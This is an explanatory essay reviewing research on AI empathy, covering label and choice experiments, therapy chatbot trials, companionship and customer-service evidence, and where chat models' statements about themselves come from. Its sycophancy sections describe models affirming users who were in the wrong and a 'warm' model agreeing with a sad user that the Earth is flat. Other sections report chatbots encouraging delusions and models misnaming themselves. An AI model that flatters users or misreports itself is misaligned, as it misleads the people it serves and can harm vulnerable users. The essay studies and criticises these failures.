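Chatbot users normally know that a machine wrote the replies, but blind ratings hide this. To test how much that knowledge matters, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues kept the text the same and changed its supposed author. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), they report nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-generated replies labelled as human or AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic, more supportive and more authentic when they believed a person had written them. The difference appeared with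 longer and shorter replies, with different response delays and with several language models.

The human label did not raise ratings equally for every kind of empathy. In one study, researchers prompted the AI to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or care. According to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, replies that emphasised understanding got almost the same ratings under both labels, while those that emphasised feeling or care got higher ratings under the human label. A general dislike of AI should have lowered the ratings of all three kinds under the AI label. Instead, people seem much more willing to believe that an AI understands them than that it shares their feelings or cares about them.

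Participants also gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies when they suspected on their own that the writer had used AI. Perry's account predicts this, but the view that only a being with feelings can empathize can also explain it.

Telling people which replies came from AI reduced the AI advantage in one study and removed it in two others. In Ovsyannikova's study, knowing the source cut GPT-4's lead by more than half, from 0.65 points to 0.27 against the selected lay writers and from 0.83 to 0.38 against the crisis responders. In Yin's experiment, people felt equally heard by human and AI replies when each carried its true label. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which AI therapy transcripts lost their lead once readers learned that AI had produced them, although the study used only three AI transcripts and three human ones.

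In the Manchester and Durham studies, however, the researchers did not tell participants who had written the messages. Many guessed correctly, and the University of Manchester says that these people did not benefit less. Perhaps working out the source after reading a useful suggestion affects people differently from seeing an "AI" label first. The source may also have mattered less because much of the benefit came from practical advice, and a breathing exercise, for example, works equally well whoever recommends it.

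### Choosing who replies

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which replies people would read. Rubin, Perry and colleagues also let people choose, and they report in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* that people seeking emotional engagement consistently chose a human. Wenger and colleagues ran four studies centred on such a choice. In the first, people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as going to tell their father at last how much they cared and finding that he had died in his sleep. After each situation, participants picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", knowing that the reply would come from that source. They then rated the reply on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel cared for". ChatGPT-4o supplied the AI replies in the first, second and fourth studies,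 and the third reused the replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments.

| Study | Participants | Situations | Human writers | Choices that went to the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | 20 imagined, all painful | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 | 196 students | 20 imagined, all painful | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 (empathy), 0.84 (feeling heard) |
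| 3 | 195 students | 16 imagined, half of them happy | Selected lay writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 (empathy), 0.21 (feeling heard) |
| 4 | 148 adults online, 140 of whom rated replies | Six of their own | People recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 (empathy), 0.26 (feeling heard) |

In all four studies, people chose humans more often than AI, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they did choose. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

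The preference for humans was reliable but not strong. Participants chose AI around 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Preferences also varied widely between participants. In the first study, 61% mostly chose humans, 25% mostly chose AI, and the rest split their choices evenly. Some participants may have switched decks out of curiosity, as people tend to when they have to make the same choice twenty times.

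AI's lead in the ratings shrank sharply in the third study. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the better human writers, which may be right, but they had also replaced half of the painful situations with happy ones. Ovsyannikova had already found a smaller AI advantage in happy situations. The table averages the ratings over both kinds of situation, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed. AI's lead in the painful situations alone would be a better guide to the effect of the human writers.

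The fourth study is the most realistic. Participants described six events from their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a reply from a person or from AI, knowing that the researchers would get real replies to two of them. For the human replies, a different person wrote to each participant. Again, people preferred humans but rated AI higher. However, the comparison of ratings includes only the 119 people who got one reply of each kind. It leaves out anyone who asked for a human every time, because they received no AI reply.

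This may not be a paradox, because a choice and a rating measure different things. Somebody may choose "HUMAN" because she wants a person to know that her father has died, then find that the person wrote two clumsy sentences, without contradicting herself. Consistent with this reading, AI had no reliable lead over good human writers on feeling connected to the responder or on how authentic the reply felt. Wenger and colleagues offer a less flattering possible explanation, that people avoid AI advice in general, on matters from dating to moral dilemmas, and that empathy is one more case.

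The studies also tested Perry's claim about effort and partly supported it. The more effort people thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it, and this link was stronger for human replies. In the second study, one extra point of perceived effort went with a full point more empathy for human replies and 0.59 points more for AI replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had made more effort, and human replies lose the benefit of effort that readers do not notice. Perhaps participants judged the AI's replies as though a person had written them, since three careful paragraphs would take a person some time.

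Price and convenience hardly affected these choices. In the first three studies, both decks gave an immediate reply. Outside the laboratory, a person is often asleep, busy or tired of the subject. Ong says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that he can text an AI at 2 a.m. and it will answer for as long as he needs. The label experiments with Perry suggest that some people would rather wait for a human, and the Harvard institute quotes the finding that they will wait "a substantial amount of time." Wenger's participants also couldn't choose somebody they already knew, which is the option most people would try first.

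### Recognising emotion and empathy

Writing a sympathetic reply, recognising what someone feels and judging someone else's reply are different skills. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested the third in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They used 200 text conversations in which one party described a problem and the other offered support. Three experts, a larger group of online crowdworkers and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the support on 21 questions from four sets of guidelines. The questions included how far the supporter validated the other party's emotions and how far the supporter encouraged them to say more.

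Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts. The models were more reliable than the crowdworkers on all four sets of guidelines. The medians don't show that Gemini beat the experts, because Gemini was compared with the middle rating of the three experts, which smooths out individual quirks, while each expert was compared with another single expert. The comparison between Gemini and the crowdworkers is fair because both were measured against the middle rating.

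This also matters for the blind ratings, many of which came from lay people recruited online. Random disagreement among such judges would only make a difference between human and AI replies harder to detect, but a shared taste could create one. One of the four sets of guidelines treats unsolicited advice as a fault, along with dismissing the other person's emotions and turning the conversation to oneself. Under those guidelines, the advice in so many AI replies could count against them, even if readers liked it. Even the experts agreed much more on whether a reply contained practical advice (0.77) than on whether the supporter had shown understanding by paraphrasing (0.43), and the second is closer to what most people mean by empathy.

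*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models did on five multiple-choice tests of recognising and handling emotions, taken in December 2024 and January 2025. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about the best way to handle an emotion, one's own or another person's. The models averaged 81% correct, from 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 84% for ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. The people in the original validation studies averaged 56%.

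The human participants were mainly students, university staff and online workers, so the models were compared with ordinary test-takers, not therapists. The effect sizes, about 1.1 to 4.1 standard deviations, look very large partly because Schlegel and colleagues compared samples of different people with ten runs of each of six models, and a model tends to repeat its answers.

The tests might also have been in the models' training data. Complete question lists for three of the five are online. But copyright protects the questions of a fourth, on regulating one's own emotions at work, and the models averaged 86% on it against 56% for people, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests that were, on average, about as hard for people as the originals, although one was much too easy, with people scoring 93% on it and 69% on the original.

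These results are good evidence that models have something that works like cognitive empathy, at least on written tests. But the test questions state everything that matters in a few sentences, and their answer keys are based on expert opinion or psychological theory. A real person may leave out the important part or feel something the theory does not predict. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* describes models' abilities as uneven across perceiving emotions, reasoning about them and interacting with people, so a high score on questions like the one about Alfonso's relief may not carry over to a conversation.

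In *SENSE-7*, a language model tried to predict, on a five-level scale, how empathic users had found their own conversations with an AI. It picked the right level 49% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, but its predictions correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.37.

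## AI empathy in therapy, companionship and customer service

A reply can get the highest ratings for empathy and still leave its reader no better off a month later. A therapist's empathy should help a depressed patient recover, a friend's should make someone feel less alone, and a customer service agent's should calm a passenger whose suitcase is missing. The best evidence on whether chatbots can do any of this comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot. Researchers have run several for therapy and fewer for companionship. In customer service, much of the public evidence comes from companies reporting their own results.

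### Therapy chatbots compared with a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a text chatbot for psychotherapy, and trained it on expert dialogues between therapists and patients. The dialogues followed cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, had generalised anxiety disorder or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each person to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot's users received a daily prompt to talk to it for four weeks, and use was optional for the next four. Those who used it sent 260 messages on average.

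In all three groups, symptoms fell more among people given Therabot than among people on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns.

Part of that improvement would probably have come anyway, because people tend to join a trial when they feel at their worst. The comparison with the waiting list accounts for this, but it does not show what caused the additional improvement. Participants received Therabot's sympathetic tone together with CBT techniques, daily reminders and the relief of finally doing something about a problem. A good workbook and a daily text message might also have helped more than being on the waiting list. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to compare Therabot with an equal amount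 of in-person therapy.

Therabot users also reported a bond with the software. Their scores for *therapeutic alliance*, which combines the patient's bond with the therapist and their agreement on the goals of therapy, were similar to those in ordinary outpatient therapy. Montemayor and colleagues doubted that simulated empathy would bring clinical benefits to patients who knew it was simulated. People who signed up for a chatbot trial presumably knew, and they got better, which is some evidence against that doubt. But the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from perceived empathy, or whether an attentive clinician would have achieved more.

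Staff also supervised Therabot during the trial. They had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected another 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. That is a lot for about a hundred users. The results therefore don't show how a similar chatbot would perform if someone downloaded it and used it unsupervised, and the Dartmouth researchers warn that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

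Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher on the trial, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that "there is no replacement for in-person care". He adds that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For most of those patients the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment, so comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is fairly close to the choice they actually have.

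### Trials against human therapists

Two trials published in 2026 come closer to testing whether AI can replace people. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After twelve weeks, anxiety on a 21-point scale had fallen by 2.17 points more in the AI group than in the therapy group. Well-being also improved more in the AI group than in either other group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

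The AI beat human therapy for anxiety, but the therapy in that comparison did not work for anxiety. The AI group's advantage over the waiting list was 2.15 points, almost exactly its advantage over group therapy, so the students in group therapy ended up, on average, no less anxious than the students who got nothing. Group therapy did reduce depression compared with the waiting list, according to *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, which seems to report on the same trial. Among students who started in the clinical range for anxiety, 56.5% of the AI group had left it by the end, against 10.4% of the therapy group. The AI group still led on anxiety and well-being at follow-up.

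Group therapy also divides one therapist's attention among several people. Students too shy to speak in the group may have received very little of it, while the chatbot answered every student individually, though it is only a guess that shyness affected the result. A fairer test of empathy would give each student an hour alone with a therapist.

The other trial compared AI with individual human attention, though only in writing and in small amounts. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave Swedish patients a nine-week online course. Most of them handed in homework about once a week and received written feedback on it. Thirteen therapists, ten of them psychology students in their final term of clinical training, wrote the feedback for half of these patients. OpenAI models wrote it for the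 other half. The trial used a model that the researchers call o4 in the first weeks and then GPT-5.1. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent and never changed one.

With approval from the Swedish ethics authority, the researchers also led some patients to believe that AI feedback came from a person, and others that a therapist's feedback came from AI. One further group took the course without feedback, and another was on a waiting list.

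People who took the course improved far more on average than those who waited, by 1.23 standard deviations. The difference between AI and human feedback was 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. However, the trial stopped at 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and was too small to show that the two kinds of feedback were equally effective. The researchers had decided to call AI feedback "non-inferior" only if they could rule out its being worse than human feedback by more than 3.32 points on a 68-point scale. The plausible range for the difference ran from 3.62 points in one direction to 5.91 in the other, so either kind of feedback could still be meaningfully better.

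Patients' beliefs about the source had no detectable effect on their symptoms or the alliance. Before the course began, they had rated it as more credible if they imagined a human giving the feedback. In experiments on single replies, people also generally value the same words less when they are labelled as AI-written. This trial suggests that a lower opinion of AI feedback need not lead to a worse recovery, although each combination of true and believed source had only about 44 patients. When the researchers later offered to reveal who had written the feedback, only about a fifth of the participants wanted to know.

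That last result is only limited evidence against the view that people need to know somebody cared. Notes on a homework exercise are the kind of help for which Rubin and colleagues expected the source to matter least. A patient who has practised asking a stranger for directions mainly needs to know what to try next. The course was also the same whoever wrote the notes, so the feedback had limited room to change the outcome, and a psychologist was still responsible for every message.

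### Good on empathy, weaker on the individual

Trials measure whether patients improve but provide little information about what the chatbot did in the session. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and his colleagues, examined this directly. According to Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* for PsyPost, 65 students with mild or moderate problems, such as perfectionism or nerves about giving presentations, each had one half-hour session of CBT with a chatbot. A second model in the background tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move from building rapport to working on the problem and then to closing the session.

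Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 out of 66 counts as competent. The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, while human therapists in earlier studies that used the same scale averaged 40.3, just above the cutoff. When the researchers compared the chatbot with only the six human studies that had the best methods, they found no significant difference.

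The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, such as expressing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse on the techniques specific to CBT, a difference the overall score doesn't show. It often failed to identify the belief behind a student's problem, guide the student to recognise it, or adapt the technique to the student. Suppose a student says she is nervous about a presentation. A chatbot can sympathise and suggest rehearsing in front of a mirror, which is decent advice for most people. But if she is nervous because she believes one mistake will show everyone she never deserved her place, rehearsing may reinforce that belief.

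The comparison with humans is rough because the scorers knew they were reading a chatbot's transcripts, the scale was meant for recordings in which raters can hear tone of voice, and the human therapists had seen different patients. The split between general and technical skills is harder to dismiss, because the same scorers rated both in the same sessions. It also fits the blind ratings of single replies, since a judge who reads one opening message sees mostly general skills, before there has been time to find the underlying belief.

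With more serious conditions, failing to adapt can be dangerous. Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, compared the responses of GPT-4o and other models with what therapists consider good practice. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some critical conditions, for instance by encouraging a client's delusions. Newer and larger models had the same faults. GPT-4o is now an old model, and developers may have fixed some of this since. Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapeutic alliance needs human characteristics such as an identity and something at stake, an objection that applies whichever model is used. Therabot's alliance scores count against this argument if an alliance is whatever patients report on the questionnaire,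 but not if the therapist must also take part in it.

### Agreement in place of concern

Moore and colleagues think the models probably encouraged delusions because of *sycophancy*, which is agreement that pleases the user but is untruthful or bad for them. Sycophancy is easy to mistake for empathy. Suppose Tom has lost his job and dreads telling his father, so he tells a chatbot that he will pretend to go to work until he finds another one. A reply can acknowledge how ashamed he feels without approving of the plan, but a sycophantic reply does both, and Tom may well rate it as more empathetic. Maya would worry about what happens when his father finds out, because she cares how Tom's life goes, even if that sometimes means annoying him.

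Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They gave the models requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. The models affirmed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

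To find out how sycophantic replies affect people, the researchers had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight turns. Half got a model that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems do, and half got one that did not. On a seven-point scale, the first group came away about one point surer that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair things. As an additional check, the researchers analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person, in which 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies and 75% after critical ones.

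Participants rated replies from the model that had this effect as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Developers who train models on users' ratings, or judge them by how often users return, will tend to get more sycophancy.

The experiment on real conflicts has two weaknesses. First, some of the 800 participants may have been in the right, and a model that told them so did nothing wrong. The experiments with imagined quarrels avoid this problem because people had already judged the behaviour to be wrong, and the effects there were larger. Second, the comparison model disapproved of the user, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies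 as approval.

The style of the replies did not affect these judgements. In one experiment, the researchers wrote agreeing and disagreeing replies in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement made people surer of themselves in either style. A chatbot could therefore be warm and still tell Tom that his plan is a bad idea.

Training a model to be warm, however, seems to make it agree with users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, one of Mistral and one of Qwen. They took real conversations between people and language models, rewrote the replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content, and trained each model on the results. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions,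 conspiracy theories and medicine.

| Question as the user put it | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With an admiring or deferential remark to the model | 5.2 |
| With a remark that the user feels sad | 11.9 |
| With a wrong answer that the user believes | 11.0 |

In one example, a user says that they have been feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

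To check whether further training of any kind would have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They seem to have kept the ability to answer correctly but used it less when a correct answer would have been unwelcome. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from human writing, which tends to combine warmth with reluctance to contradict because people soften hard truths for a friend in trouble.

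The results are worrying for therapy because the gap was widest for users who said they were sad, although these questions had right answers, unlike most of what people bring to a therapist. In Health Tech World's *AI therapy works best when patients feel emotionally connected to chatbot*, Runyu Shi of the University of Sussex says that an emotional bond with a chatbot helps people open up, but that they can get stuck in a "self-fulfilling loop" if the chatbot never challenges a dangerous belief.

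Sycophancy may also have inflated the empathy ratings, as Quartz (2026) suggests, because flattering replies tend to score well for warmth. In the Manchester and Durham experiments, practical advice mattered more than acknowledging feelings, which gives some reason to doubt that sycophancy explains the whole AI advantage. But acknowledging a feeling is different from endorsing what somebody did, and many situations in the rating studies, such as a missed promotion, involved little to endorse. Quarrels would be a better test, because whoever replies has to take a side or decline to.

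### Companionship

People talk to companion chatbots for company. Usage records show that many people want this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones like ChatGPT. Long use is poor evidence of benefit, though. Somebody might spend three hours a night with a companion because it consoles her or because she has stopped phoning her friends. In Cheng's study, participants wanted to return to the model that gave them worse advice.

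In an experiment, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each participant to talk about personal subjects (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

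By the end of the four-week experiment, participants were on average slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it caused either change or whether something else did, such as holidays or the time of year.

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Because participants chose how long to chat, this does not show that chatbots made them lonelier. The researchers accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, but they could not account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that could make someone both feel lonelier and chat more.

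The comparisons between voice and text are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. For the same amount of daily use, people who typed ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than people who spoke. However, participants chose how much time to spend, so adjusting for it means the comparison no longer rests on random assignment alone. The differences were small, around 0.03 or 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and the advantage of voice faded among heavier users.

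Automated classifiers also labelled more of ChatGPT's written messages as empathetic (about 47%) than messages from the expressive voice (43%) or the neutral one (29%). So the version that expressed the most empathy did not leave people the least lonely. Fang and colleagues suggest that people disclose more when they type and can imagine ChatGPT with whatever personality suits them, which could make them more attached.

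How people interpreted the empathy may also matter. Participants who thought the chatbot recognised their troubles and expressed concern tended to socialise more with other people by the end of the study. Those who thought it was affected by their emotions and shared them tended to depend on it more. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, and the causation could run the other way. People who already depended on the chatbot may have wanted to believe that it felt something.

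The experiment is a weak test of the fear that simulated empathy will displace human empathy. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for under 28 minutes. Most had never used a companion chatbot, and about half were married or in a relationship. A month of short, assigned conversations provides little evidence about lonely people who confide in the same chatbot every night for years. To study them, researchers would have to follow people for much longer and include some who agreed not to use a chatbot.

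### Customer service

Customer service appeared next to "communication and empathy" on the 2023 list, and it has the best-known field evidence on AI at work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Agents got it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting, although the order was not random.

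Customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work declined slightly. Customers wrote more politely and asked for a manager less often.

Customers demanded a manager less often, which suggests they felt better treated, and that is part of the purpose of empathy in customer service. But a person still read each complaint and chose what to send, so the study is evidence that AI can help an inexperienced agent sound like a good one. It does not show how the same customers would have reacted without a human agent. They might also have been politer because agents fixed their problems faster.

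In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

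Neither announcement is good evidence about empathy. The first came from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to appear efficient. Equal satisfaction scores mean little unless the assistant and the agents dealt with similar customers. If the assistant handled questions about when a payment was due, while the agents handled customers contacted by a debt collector by mistake, equal scores would make the assistant look better than it was. The 2025 reversal is more believable, since companies seldom admit that they cut too far, but it does not show what went wrong. The assistant may have sounded cold, or it may have sounded kind but been unable to cancel the debt.

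## Where a chat model's answers about itself come from

GPT-4 paired customer service with empathy in March 2023, before Klarna announced its assistant and Dartmouth published its trial of Therabot, so its answer cannot have drawn on either. A chat model's answer about itself can draw on the text it was trained on, the later training that gave it a character, the system prompt and the question. Each can supply some true information about the model, but the model can combine them in one fluent sentence, and a reader cannot tell which part came from which source.

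### Text older than the model

Developers gather most of a model's training text before the model exists, so that text cannot include results for the finished model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* gives September 2024 as GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text more or less stops. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 11 months later, in August 2025. GPT-5 therefore learned about ChatGPT from text that described earlier models or speculated about later ones.

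Text about older models can still be accurate about a new model where the new one resembles them. Articles from 2022 criticized language models for inventing references, and a model that repeated this criticism about itself in 2023 would have been correct. Many of the same articles described chatbots that could not search the web or view photographs. A chat model that said this about itself today would often be wrong, because developers have since added both abilities to many products.

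People had also been writing for years about which jobs machines might take over. ChatGPT's reply to Pringle in February 2023 includes a similar passage about decades of automation in manufacturing and data processing. GPT-4 could have put together most of its list from such writing without any information about its own abilities.

### The list from Alpaca

A forum post provides a rough check on this. Its author, who had no access to GPT-4, asked Alpaca for a list of jobs that GPT-4 could take over completely, starting the next day. Alpaca was a small research model from Stanford University, far weaker than GPT-4. It listed nine jobs, seven of which have a counterpart on GPT-4's list.

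| Alpaca's list | Closest job on GPT-4's list |
|---|---|
| Transcriptionists | Transcriptionist |
| Interpreters and translators | Translator |
| Customer service representatives | Customer service representative |
| Telemarketers | Telemarketer |
| Administrative assistants | Virtual assistant |
| Accounting clerks | Bookkeeper |
| Writers | Copywriter |
| Web designers | None |
| Graphic designers | None |

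Alpaca, a much weaker model, listed many of the same jobs as GPT-4, which would be odd if GPT-4 had worked out its list from knowledge of its own abilities. Alpaca couldn't have known about those abilities, since Stanford released it before OpenAI unveiled GPT-4. But both models had learned from large amounts of text in which people discussed automation. Alpaca's inclusion of graphic designers also suggests that its answers came from such text. It makes little sense as a report of Alpaca's own abilities, since Alpaca could only generate text, but AI image generators had been in the news throughout 2022.

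This is suggestive, but it does not settle the matter. The jobs on both lists mostly consist of handling words, which is what language models do. The people who wrote about automation may simply have been right, in which case a GPT-4 with perfect self-knowledge would have listed many of the same jobs. Alpaca was also not an independent witness. The Stanford researchers had trained it on example answers generated by an older OpenAI model, so it may have picked up an OpenAI model's habits along with the public's opinions. Nor did the forum author record the exact question, and a single answer from each model is very little to go on. (The author agreed with Alpaca about customer service and, more tentatively, about copywriters, but thought most of the other jobs were safe for the time being.)

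A better test would be to ask GPT-4 which jobs a far weaker model could take over. If it listed the same twenty jobs, its answer would not depend on the abilities of the model it was asked about.

### A character and the rules for describing it

After the first stage of training, developers can correct some of what a model learned from old text. They know the model's name, its maker and whether it accepts images, so they can train it on conversations that contain the right answers. They can also train it to give stock answers, and ChatGPT's statement to Pringle that it had no emotions was probably one of these.

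Two companies have published the documents that guide this training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or insufficiently beneficial AI to a few causes, including models' limited knowledge of themselves. It is also meant to displace some of the ideas about AI in older text. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as neither the robot of science fiction nor a digital human, and to explore its existence "with curiosity and openness".

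Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates training material from the document, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant and rankings of possible replies, and Anthropic can train later versions on this material. So when a later Claude describes its character, it may be drawing on text that an earlier Claude generated about the kind of model Anthropic hoped to build.

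A model's description of its character can still be accurate if it was trained in. If Anthropic trains a model to be curious and also to describe itself as curious, and both attempts succeed, the description is accurate. But training a model to describe itself as good at mental arithmetic does not improve its arithmetic, so a description of an ability is only as reliable as the tests the developer ran before writing the description.

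OpenAI's equivalent is its *Model Spec*. OpenAI calls the document descriptive in many ways, but also a target for how it wants its models to behave. Its statements about how a model should behave are therefore weak evidence that the model already behaves that way. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

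The 2023 list would be a good test of both parts of that update, because GPT-4 accepted the premise that it could replace twenty jobs and the table gave no limits on what it could do. Such a rule, however, mostly affects how a model phrases its answer. A model can follow an instruction to be clear about its limits and still get them wrong, because the instruction does not list them. Such documents also go out of date. The same update removed guidance that OpenAI had written for the generation of models before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

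### What only the system prompt can supply

Some of a chat model's abilities depend on the product it runs in rather than the model itself. In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, which it describes as using the same underlying model as o3 but with more time to think. ChatGPT users could generate images with o3 but not with o3-pro. If someone asked the model whether it could draw a picture, the right answer depended on which product they were using.

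Tools also disappear. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a feature for editing documents and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant. Any ChatGPT guide written before then might recommend canvas, and a model that relied on it would offer users a feature they no longer had.

The system prompt can solve this problem because the developer or operator can rewrite it at any time without retraining the model. It can list the tools that are switched on and give the model's name and today's date. The model also has to be given the time of day, and in October 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional, still experimental setting that does this periodically. The company also began letting businesses that build agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) replace the list of tools in the middle of a session, so a correct answer about what an agent can do may be wrong minutes later.

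The name of the model answering can also change during a conversation. Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to pass sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a different model. When OpenAI changed this arrangement in October 2025, it promised that ChatGPT would still tell users which model was active if they asked. To do this, OpenAI presumably has to supply each model with its name or train each one to answer correctly.

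A new system prompt can also change a model's manner. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update". The model could have described its personality differently before and after the update and been accurate both times.

### Models that give the wrong name

A model's own name should be among the easiest facts for a developer to teach it. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" and collected ten answers from each. They sent the question through APIs, which let software query a model.

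| Answer | Number out of 250 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| Right generation or series only | 32 | 12.8% |
| Right developer or model family only | 109 | 43.6% |
| Wrong model from the right developer | 26 | 10.4% |
| Wrong developer | 63 | 25.2% |

Many of the answers were true but vague. Four versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave only the name "Qwen" in 39 of 40 answers, which is perhaps all that most users want to know. But 89 answers, more than a third, were wrong. All 20 exact answers came from two models, Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3.

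The wrong answers could be very consistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made by another Chinese company, identified itself as OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini ten times out of ten, and Claude-Sonnet-5 identified itself as GPT-5 just as often. People who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask again and trust the answer more if it is repeated, which in both cases would have made them more confident in a false answer.

Users of a developer's own app may well get better answers, since the app can put the model's name in its system prompt. There is also some doubt about the scoring, because Yan and colleagues marked each answer against the model named in the API request, assuming the service had supplied that model. *Forty Questions* (2026) checked this assumption for a number of services by identifying models from their one-word answers. It reports 92 matches with the advertised model and four mismatches, which appeared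 in all three runs.

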